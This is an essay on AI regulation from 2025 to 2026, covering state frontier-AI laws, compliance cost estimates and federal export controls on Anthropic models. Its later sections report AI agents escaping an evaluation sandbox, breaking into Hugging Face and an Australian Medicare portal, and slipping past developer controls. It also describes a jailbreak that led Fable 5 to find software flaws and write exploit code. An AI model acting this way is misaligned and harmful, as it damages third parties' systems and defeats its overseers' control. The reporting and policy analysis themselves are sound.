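In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation under SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety commitments when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied. Nolan (2026) reported that the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

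A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment during an internal evaluation of hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face. Supporters of development rules had warned about this type of event, which happens inside a developer and involves no criminal customer. But Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local.

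Late amendments to SB 53 had limited some categories of incident to those that cause actual harm. The loss-of-control category did not apply because nobody had died or been injured. The deception category was a closer fit because the models had got around OpenAI's controls. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* argues that the act excludes safety tests like this one. That reading is debatable, because the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. Even if the exclusion did not apply, the state would have had to show that the models used deception and that the episode revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

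State attorneys general turned to broader laws. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had violated consumer protection law, according to *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (Insurance Journal, 2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also began investigating OpenAI over the breach, according to *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026, citing Politico). He said he was watching whether AI companies complied with consumer protection, data security and other general laws. These laws do not depend on a compute threshold or a number of injuries, but prosecutors will have to show that they apply to an escaped model.

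In July, Wiener told KQED that he still considered the law strong but did not think the work was finished. By September he was calling the narrower approach a mistake, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that he and legislators from New York and Illinois also called on AI companies to form a safety pact.

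OpenAI asked California to go further and require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to strengthen security throughout development. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors but might also be necessary. California could reduce the harm to smaller competitors by applying the new duties only to large developers, as it did with the framework requirement.

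### Too weak, or too many versions

ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to check compliance. The attorney general must rely on news reports, whistleblower tips and suspicion. Newsom conceded that the bill "does a little, not enough". The Hugging Face breach supports the objection, since the public learned of it from the companies involved and the law did not require OpenAI to tell anyone. Illinois's audits should help with checking compliance, but they will not make more incidents reportable or strengthen weak frameworks.

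The opposite complaint is that each new state law adds to a patchwork. Levi and colleagues used that word for the Illinois act, but another law firm, Crowell & Moring, described the three laws as "essentially a national framework" in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The second description is more accurate so far, because the laws share their main definitions and a developer can usually satisfy all three by following the strictest. For example, a developer that reports an incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline.

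One state can raise the standard for the whole country. A developer that hires an auditor for Illinois has in effect accepted audits everywhere, although California and New York both considered mandatory outside review and dropped it. Pritzker defended the Illinois law by saying that Congress and the president ought to pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to, Capitol News Illinois reported.

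State laws may also start to diverge. A Michigan bill, H.B. 4668, would cover models that cost as little as $5 million in computing power if the developer had spent at least $100 million on models over the previous year. This would include cheaper models that the three existing laws leave out, so a developer could no longer use one list of covered models for every state.

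## What compliance costs and whether it slows innovation

Opponents of nearly every law and bill described so far said that it would hold back innovation, but few estimated by how much. Rules on AI can cost a company money through compliance staff and paperwork, delayed releases, uncertainty about what the law requires, and differences between state laws. Economists have mostly estimated the cost of paperwork, which is the easiest to measure. For frontier developers, this cost is probably small compared with that of any long delay.

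### California's estimate for automated decisions

The most detailed American estimate concerns rules on use. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which enforces the state's consumer privacy law, commissioned outside economists to assess its draft rules on automated decisions, risk assessments and cybersecurity audits. Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, multiplied hours of work by hourly wages. After talking to people in industry, they allowed 120 hours for a risk assessment, at the average wage of clerks, compliance officers and lawyers:

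120 hours × $56.40 = $6,768 per firm

The rules on automated decisions mainly required firms to tell people about a system and let them opt out of it. The economists assumed that a software developer would spend four to six hours a day on this for 60 working days:

240 hours × $91.14 = $21,874

360 hours × $91.14 = $32,810

They expected each later year to cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first.

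These figures cover only the costs that the new rules added to those of existing law. A full risk assessment takes months and involves several employees, but Behnke and colleagues assumed that older laws already required most of the work. They also left out the revenue firms would lose by abandoning some uses of data, because they thought the law on unfair practices already prohibited those uses. A firm that had neglected the older laws would therefore pay much more.

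In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, Rinehart (2025) objects that many small firms would have to hire consultants, who would charge $17,760 for the same 120 hours at $148 an hour. The criticism is fair, but his ten-year totals are much too high. He says the official figures for risk assessments imply a cost of $4 billion to $7 billion. Those figures are $207 million in the first year and at most $62 million in each later year, or no more than $765 million over ten years.

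The California Privacy Protection Agency estimated in its *Major Regulations Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) that its automated-decision rules would cost $835 million in the first year, out of $3.5 billion for the whole package. The total depended heavily on how many firms the rules covered. The agency had little data on that, so it averaged three scenarios, in which the rules reached 25, 50 or 100 percent of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law.

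In 2025 the agency narrowed the rules to technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgment in significant decisions. It estimated, from its own knowledge of how businesses use such technology, that the narrower rules would cover 5,233 firms. The agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* put the ten-year cost of the whole package at $4.8 billion, down from $9.7 billion, partly because the agency had also changed its assumptions about cybersecurity audits. The automated-decision rules account for $448 million of the total, or about $8,600 a year per firm. The audits, which have little to do with AI, account for 71 percent, so the $4.8 billion figure overstates the cost of regulating AI.

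The California Chamber of Commerce called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin" and said that even by its estimates, tens of thousands of Californians would lose their jobs. The final estimate was a loss of 92,000 jobs in the first year and a gain of 358,000 by the tenth. The gain depends on a fall in cybercrime worth $111 billion in the tenth year, about fifty times the $2.2 billion that Californians reported losing to cybercrime in 2023. Unreported crime and growing losses can't easily explain a gap that large, so the projected job gains deserve little weight.

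Rinehart treats California's figures as a lower bound for laws such as Colorado's 2024 act, which is plausible for a company with no compliance system to build on. Rules on AI use can also be expensive for governments, because they make many decisions about people. AEI's *The hidden price tag of California's AI oversight bill* reports that, according to California's fiscal analysts, AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions, might cost state agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Agencies supplied many of the underlying figures, and an agency that wants a larger budget has a reason to overestimate its costs.

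### Estimates for the EU AI Act

American critics often cite a figure of 17 percent for the compliance cost of Europe's AI Act. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes it as an increase of up to 17 percent in development costs, while *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) describes it as up to 17 percent of a system's total cost. These are different quantities, since an extra €17 on a €100 system is 14.5 percent of the new total. Both papers take the number from Laurer and colleagues (2021), who worked on a study for the European Commission and presented the figure as a ceiling for high-risk systems at companies that did not yet meet any of the requirements.

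The Commission's 2021 impact assessment gave a lower estimate. For an average high-risk system costing €170,000, it estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for compliance and another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or about 5 to 9 percent of the system's cost in total. The Commission had an interest in a low figure because it was proposing the law. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* cites a much higher estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system.

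None of these numbers is much use for estimating the cost of regulating frontier models. Economists produced the 2021 estimates for high-risk applications, such as hiring software, before European lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models.

### Estimates for frontier developers

Legislative analysts usually estimate what a bill will cost the state, not what it will cost companies. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations reported in August 2025 that an earlier version of SB 53, which still required audits, would cost the state's Justice Department about $2 million a year for eight staff and outside consultants. The committee gave no figure for developers. The California Legislative Analyst's Office expected the new commission in a proposed ballot measure on frontier AI to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, which the state would recover mainly through fees, assessments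 and penalties.

The nearest official estimate for developers comes from a federal rule that never took effect. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed the detailed reporting rule that Biden's executive order had called for, in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Companies would have notified the bureau every quarter and answered its follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies, all of them "well-resourced", according to Paul, Weiss' *Commerce Proposes Rule to Collect Frontier AI and Computing Cluster Data*. It estimated the work at 5,000 hours a year in total:

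5,000 hours ÷ 15 companies = 333 hours per company

Three trade groups said this estimate was far too low but, according to Rinehart, did not offer their own. He quotes the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who guessed $570,000 to $815,500 a year per company. Rinehart also prompted three AI models to estimate the hours as if they were compliance officers. The estimates were 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. He takes such results as a sign that official estimates are too low. But the models had no records of actual compliance work, and the highest estimate was about four times the lowest, which suggests guesswork.

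Official estimates of paperwork have a poor record. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of them and found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. Because the errors went in both directions, they are a reason to distrust the 333-hour estimate but not to assume that the true number is higher.

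### A large developer and a small deployer

There is no published estimate of what SB 53 costs companies, so the best available method is to compare two hypothetical companies under a range of assumptions. One is a frontier developer with just over $500 million in annual revenue, which makes it one of the smallest companies subject to SB 53's main duties. The other is a deployer with 60 employees and $10 million in revenue, slightly too large for the exemption in Colorado's 2024 act. It uses one AI system that requires an impact assessment.

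In the low case, the developer needs 333 hours at a lawyer's wage of $100.61 an hour, and the deployer needs California's 120 hours at $56.40 an hour. In the high case, the developer employs five specialists at $300,000 each and spends $500,000 on outside advisers. The deployer pays a consultant $148 an hour for 580 hours, the highest figure any of the AI models gave Rinehart for a risk assessment.

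| | Developer: cost | Developer: share of revenue | Deployer: cost | Deployer: share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low case | $33,500 | 0.007% | $6,768 | 0.07% |
| High case | $2 million | 0.4% | $85,840 | 0.9% |

The deployer spends much less money than the developer, but the share of its revenue is about ten times larger in the low case and twice as large in the high case. The developer's low figure is surely too low for SB 53, because writing and following a safety framework takes more work than answering a quarterly survey. If the deployer used five systems that each needed an assessment, its costs in the high case would exceed 4 percent of its revenue, whereas a developer can cover all its models with one framework.

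Economy-wide totals differ in the same direction. If 15 developers each spent $2 million a year, the national cost would be $30 million a year. At the midpoint of the original per-firm estimate, the narrowed rules on automated decisions would cost 5,233 firms about $143 million in the first year in California alone. These figures leave out what each rule achieves, so they cannot show which is better value for money.

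For a frontier developer, $2 million is also small compared with the cost of training. *SB 53 FAQs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that a training run at the law's threshold costs in the high tens of millions of dollars. At $80 million, compliance would add 2.5 percent to the cost of one run. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites estimates of hundreds of millions of dollars for a whole frontier training programme in 2026, and reports that the cost of the largest runs has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020. If the legal duties stay the same, their share of a developer's costs will keep falling.

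### The cost of waiting

A mandatory delay could cost a developer far more than paperwork. Suppose a new model would bring in an extra $200 million a month and cost $100 million a month to run. A 90-day government review would then postpone $300 million in gross profit:

3 months × ($200 million − $100 million) = $300 million

That is 150 times the developer's annual compliance cost in the high case above. The company would earn some of the money later, but not all of it if a competitor released a better model in the meantime. Customers would also go without the model for three months, a loss that would not appear in any company's accounts.

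The size of this figure explains much of the industry's hostility to licensing. It doesn't count against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which let a developer publish its report on the day it releases the model. SB 1047 set no waiting period either, but it would have barred release while an unreasonable risk remained, so a developer with worrying test results might have waited for months. That delay would have been useful only if the worry was justified.

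Delays can occur even when no statute regulates frontier AI development. CSIS reports that on June 12, 2026, the federal government used an export control directive to cut off access to two Anthropic models for people who were not US citizens. Developers can't plan for such an order the way they can for a review set out in advance by law.

### Pricing legal uncertainty

The boldest prediction about SB 1047 was that uncertainty over liability would cause "substantial portions" of California's AI industry to close or leave the state. It came from *Economic Impacts of 2024 Bills* (2024), a presentation by the consulting firm Encina Advisors on a California Chamber of Commerce website. The presentation called the potential loss difficult to quantify and gave no estimate of compliance costs. Instead it listed what California stood to lose, including 32 of the 50 AI companies that Forbes considered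 most promising and an industry with 111,259 jobs. That category covers most research in the physical, engineering and life sciences, and few of those employers would have trained a model large enough for the bill to cover.

Encina Advisors also asked whether researchers' salaries and data purchases would count towards the bill's $100 million threshold, but the final text counted only spending on computing power. Its concern about safeguards was sounder. Researchers had found ways around those of every major chatbot, so a developer might never be confident that no unreasonable risk remained. The final bill required only reasonable care, but a cautious board might still have held back a useful model because nobody could predict how a jury would apply that standard.

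SB 53 greatly reduces this cost for developers by capping fines at $1 million per violation and leaving out the duty of care. The omission also leaves victims less protected, because an open-ended duty makes companies take precautions that no statute lists. European fines are higher, at up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide revenue. *Red Teaming AI Policy* argues that high compliance costs and heavy fines together encourage companies to obey the letter of the law while avoiding its purpose, for instance by structuring their products to escape the strictest category. Estimates based on hours of work leave out both the cost of this avoidance and the protection that the public loses.

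### Fifty sets of rules

The cost of differing state laws depends on how much they differ. California's and New York's frontier laws have the same scope, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), so a developer can prepare most of its material once. Suppose 15 states passed near-copies and each required 100 extra hours of a lawyer's time:

15 states × 100 hours × $100.61 = about $151,000 a year

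That is 0.03 percent of the hypothetical developer's revenue. The cost would grow quickly if states required different tests or set conflicting standards for the model itself, because a developer would then have to repeat technical work or build the model to meet the strictest rule.

Developers that sell in Europe already bear much of this compliance cost. CSIS found that the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any of the American state laws it examined. An American disclosure law therefore adds less to these developers' costs than it would if the EU's rules didn't apply to them.

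Small deployers have less protection from a patchwork of state laws. A small firm that hires or lends in several states may need different notices and appeal procedures in each, with no legal department to write them. Behnke and colleagues noted that firms already following Colorado's or Europe's privacy law would have less to do in California, but they could not estimate how much less and assigned every firm the full cost.

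### Apps and investment after Europe's privacy law

The best evidence on regulation and innovation in software comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European privacy law that took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. It found that the law led about a third of available apps to leave, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Many of the apps that left may have been worthless. The fall in new apps matters more, because nobody can predict which ones will become popular. The paper also used a model of the app market to estimate that the law would reduce the value consumers get from apps by about a third in the long run.

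*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture investment in European and American technology companies before and after GDPR took effect. Relative to the United States, the number of weekly deals in Europe fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount raised per deal fell by 39.6 percent. The comparison removes shocks that hit both regions equally, but not a boom that happened only in America. It also covers only the first few months after the law took effect, when investors knew least about how officials would enforce it.

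*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the outside technology suppliers, such as advertising and analytics firms, used by more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began, the websites used 15 percent fewer suppliers for European visitors, and the supplier market became 17 percent more concentrated because websites tended to keep the largest suppliers. Both overall effects had faded by the end of 2018.

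These results transfer fairly well to broad rules on the use of AI. Like Colorado's 2024 act, the GDPR placed duties on ordinary firms across the economy, and a fixed cost of a few thousand dollars can end a project that earns little. The finding about suppliers probably applies too, since a small employer that needs bias-testing documents may buy its hiring software from the biggest vendor because that vendor has the paperwork ready.

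The results do not apply well to SB 53. A company that has spent tens of millions of dollars on a training run will not abandon its model to avoid writing a safety framework. A frontier law could still affect small firms indirectly if it led a large developer to stop publishing weights. None of the three studies tested for this effect, and SB 53 does not prohibit the release of any model.

### Since SB 53 took effect

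The first year under SB 53 provides little evidence about whether the law slows innovation. Investment did not collapse. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, was increasing its spending on computing about fourfold a year. But nobody knows how much it would have spent without the law, and growth this fast could hide a modest effect.

The law has also had few chances to slow a release, because few models exceed its compute threshold. Continued releases therefore show that a law that rarely applies imposes little burden, but they are weaker evidence about a law with the lower threshold that Anthropic has proposed.

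A disclosure law also gives companies little reason to relocate. New York's act covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state, so a developer would have to give up its customers there to avoid the law. The Legislative Analyst's Office said it was uncertain how the much stricter ballot measure would affect companies' research or investment in California.

### Rules that might speed adoption

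Some supporters of regulation argue that clear rules help AI spread. A hospital that can't judge a model for itself may be more willing to buy one if the developer must disclose its tests and answer for false statements. CSIS suggests that a national law could also raise foreign customers' trust in American technology. Some anecdotal support for such benefits comes from an industry expert, who told Behnke and colleagues that companies that had listed all their data to comply with privacy law later found the lists useful for marketing.

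Nobody has measured whether AI rules have this effect. Ball and Ramakrishnan predict the opposite for broad rules on AI use, since managers may avoid a technology that requires paperwork. Researchers could have tested both predictions by comparing similar firms in Colorado and a neighbouring state, but Colorado replaced its act before the duties took effect. Both predictions may be right, because duties on developers can reassure buyers who would be deterred by having to comply with duties themselves.

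### The lesson of nuclear power

Opponents of early regulation often point to nuclear energy. They argue that regulators made reactors so expensive that utilities burned coal and gas instead, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. On this view, the safety rules caused far more deaths than they prevented, and nobody noticed because the victims of pollution did not appear in accident reports. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) sets out this argument before explaining its limits.

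Engineers who have studied the rise in nuclear construction costs attribute only part of it to regulation. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that indirect expenses, such as engineering services and site supervision, caused more than half of the rise in American costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only some of that increase. The study does not rule out a larger role for regulation, because regulation can also raise indirect expenses, for example when a new standard forces builders to redo finished work.

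Winter and Bullock add that the same history includes nuclear weapons, which hardly anyone thinks private individuals should be free to buy. They argue that if AI becomes as important to military power as its strongest supporters expect, governments will regulate it in some form, and an unprepared government is likely to regulate it harshly and badly. They therefore want the government to avoid strict rules for now and spend heavily on expertise, testing and information, which they say would place a negligible burden on companies.

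The nuclear example is a serious warning about licensing. A reactor needs a regulator's approval to operate, and a regulator who is blamed for accidents, but not for pollution from the fossil fuels burned instead, will tend to set safety requirements that are too strict. An AI licensing board would face the same incentive, because people would notice a disaster it had allowed but not a medicine that a delayed model would have helped to find. SB 53 is a disclosure law and doesn't give officials this veto, so the nuclear comparison is a much weaker argument against it.

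## April to November 2026: hacking capabilities and agent incidents bring back federal checks on models

In March 2026 the White House was still asking Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, and it proposed no federal rules to replace the states' rules. By the end of June, a Commerce Department order had led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all its customers, and OpenAI had limited the launch of one of its own models at the government's request. Congress passed no new law during that time. The change followed a demonstration in April that AI models had become very good at hacking.

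### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7 Anthropic announced a general-purpose model called Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Although the model was not a specialised hacking tool, it had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use to break in), including some in every major operating system and web browser, as Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*. Mythos could also exploit such flaws without human help.

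Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named the first companies and foundations to get access, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic wanted the people who maintain important software to repair it before attackers had a similar model. By early June, about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws rated high or critical, or roughly 200 each in eight weeks, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Someone still has to write a repair for each flaw, and users have to install it.

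Critics of development rules had asked since 2023 for evidence that frontier models add to what attackers can already do. Mythos provided a good deal of that evidence by finding flaws in software that had already been through years of ordinary testing. The results also supported the critics' hope that AI would help defenders, but defenders had a head start only because Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone else.

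Officials reacted within weeks. In late April the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on computer security, met technology companies and trade groups to discuss Mythos and similar models. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported a plan to require the Pentagon to test any model that federal, state or local governments used. Under the plan, developers could still have sold untested models to other customers.

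*US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reports that the White House also opposed Anthropic's plan to share Mythos with another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve them all. Officials were trying to influence who could use a private company's model before they had any formal process for doing so. On June 2 Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organisations, after consulting the government.

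### The executive order of June 2

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI security on May 21 but called off the signing hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former chief adviser on AI, had reportedly raised concerns. Trump signed an order privately on June 2. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, calls it a scaled-back version of the May draft. But *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) and *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) both describe it as nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22.

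Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models hack well enough to count as "covered frontier models". The definition therefore depends on tested ability instead of training compute, but the order doesn't require developers to give officials models to test.

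A participating developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access to the model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, describes this as a review of up to 30 days before public release and warns that businesses may get new capabilities late. But under the order, the 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public might wait longer.

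A 30-day delay would cost the developer in the earlier example about $100 million, the hypothetical model's gross profit for a month. It would cost much less if officials tested the model while the developer was still doing its own tests.

The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, and it prioritises prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including those who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully.

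Trump had combined the two approaches that "regulate use, not development" treats as alternatives. He still described the order as a rejection of burdensome regulation. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, presents it as building on his earlier deregulation while shifting toward evaluating models before release. The national security rationale probably made the change easier for his supporters to accept. His 2025 Action Plan had already called for voluntary tests on national security grounds.

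### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Ten days later the government used a compulsory power. Anthropic had released two versions of a new model on June 9. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected Glasswing partners, while Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was available to the general public.

On the afternoon of June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the company had shut both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, this was the first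 time the administration had ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. In response, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) applies a version of the marginal risk test. Less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic gave them the same tasks. Every model Anthropic tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

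Those results implied that attackers could get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was withdrawn. Officials could reply that someone might later find a more dangerous jailbreak. Amazon's method had exposed only minor abilities, but Fable 5 was built on the same model as Mythos 5, which was better at hacking than any other model. A broader jailbreak might have given the public Mythos 5's hacking abilities. Anthropic said nobody had found one in thousands of hours of testing, although it expected that someone eventually would.

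Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Programmers make that request every day, and attackers can make it too. Narayanan and Kapoor had pointed out this difficulty in 2024, arguing that a model often can't tell who is asking or why.

Anthropic dealt with the difficulty in two ways. For Fable 5, it used classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers, and set them strictly enough to block many requests that were probably harmless. For Mythos 5, it vetted customers so it knew who was asking. Both methods have drawbacks. After the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99 percent of cases but also interrupted routine programming more often.

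### Export law applied to a chatbot

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines the two legal provisions Lutnick's letter relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

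Mayer Brown, a law firm, identifies several weaknesses in this use of them:

- The law defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify the item. The department had previously tried to control model weights, but never a model as such.
- Fable 5's users received only answers from Anthropic's servers. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had taken the view that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it did not already have that power.
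- The rule on military intelligence concerns particular countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national in the world.

The firm accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services. That basis would support a ban on access from China or Russia much better than a ban on access by a Canadian. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the government's authority. The department withdrew the directive soon afterwards, so a court may never rule on the question.

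On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. He did not yet release Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, which was meant for the public. This would make sense if officials trusted their knowledge of the customers more than they trusted the safeguards.

Lutnick ended the licence requirement on June 30, in a letter that Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes, and Fable 5 returned the next day. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to the Miami Herald. The company made four commitments:

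- It would give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards.
- It would tell the government promptly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would rate jailbreaks by how much they add to existing tools, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone can turn them into real attacks, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's discovery would score very low on the first measure. The government could use such a scale to decide in advance when to act, though the companies drafting it have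 an interest in a high threshold for intervention.

In this case, fear of misuse led the government to control the model. It had not accused Anthropic or any customer of a crime, and it acted because of what unknown foreigners might do. The licensing proposals of 2023 rested on the same reasoning. Misuse law was of little help, because American prosecutors can seldom reach a foreign intelligence officer. The letter restricted Anthropic's internal work as well as distribution, because it kept the company's foreign employees away from the models. A supporter of use-based regulation could still say that it left Anthropic free to train whatever it liked.

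### Licensing without a licensing law

OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on Anthropic. It had planned a general launch, but at the government's request it began with a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news". On July 8 the administration let the company release the model widely.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events made the process voluntary in name only. Officials decided what standard a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had a strong reason to agree to a request. In the think tank's view, this starkly contradicts the June order's ban on licensing.

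Trump's ban does not legally conflict with Lutnick's actions, because it says only that the order's section on frontier models does not authorise licensing, and Lutnick relied on export law. In practice the think tank has a good case, since a company that declines a request knows that the department can send it a letter like the one it sent Anthropic. However, two companies in one month are not enough to show that the system is permanent, and the government lifted its controls on Anthropic after only 18 days. A statutory licence might have taken much longer, but it would have come with published criteria and a right of appeal.

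The government also kept its process secret. In early August, weeks after AI agents had broken into companies' systems, officials finished the framework that the order required, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. They went through it with industry representatives on August 4 but did not publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would see the details. Outsiders did not know how it treated open-weight models or whether allied governments could count as trusted partners. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported dismay at the secrecy.

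The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Meanwhile, the NSA had taken a central role in the testing. Its deputy director wanted access to "all" AI models but did not reveal which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). Officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations.

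Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, because a developer could train a model to do badly on them and an attacker could learn from them. They could still publish the procedure without helping hackers: how long a review takes, who picks the trusted partners and how a company can challenge a decision.

Groups that otherwise disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Londoño (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, criticised it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* objects that, judging by what has leaked, the framework leaves out many of the main concerns about AI safety. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism, because officials could secretly give one political party early access to a model before an election, or hold back a model that competes with one from a company in which the president's family has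 invested. It gives no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would have no way to find out.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 was the best evidence for those who thought the government had overcorrected. Anthropic said that recalling every model with a narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry, because every developer's safeguards have such weaknesses. That argument is hard to rebut, but it only challenges how strict the government's standard was. Anthropic still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

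The Center for American Progress likewise wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Both organisations therefore want a firmer legal basis for controls on models. A critic who opposes all such controls has to argue instead that the hacking danger is too small to justify them, which became much harder after Mythos.

### Break-ins without a criminal

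The June order dealt with people who misuse AI. Over the summer and autumn, developers disclosed cases in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating software) did harmful things that nobody had asked for. In the best-known case, OpenAI models breached Hugging Face in July while being tested.

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one case, an agent broke into an Australian portal for Medicare data in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

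On September 20 OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on October 1. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it now trains frontier models with no live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

Misuse law fits these cases badly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes a person who intentionally or knowingly gets into a computer without permission. An engineer who gives an agent a lawful task and does not expect it to break into anything has no such intent, and a court cannot convict the agent because it is not a person. Prosecutors might have a case against someone who knew that an agent was breaking in and let it continue, but that covers only some of these cases.

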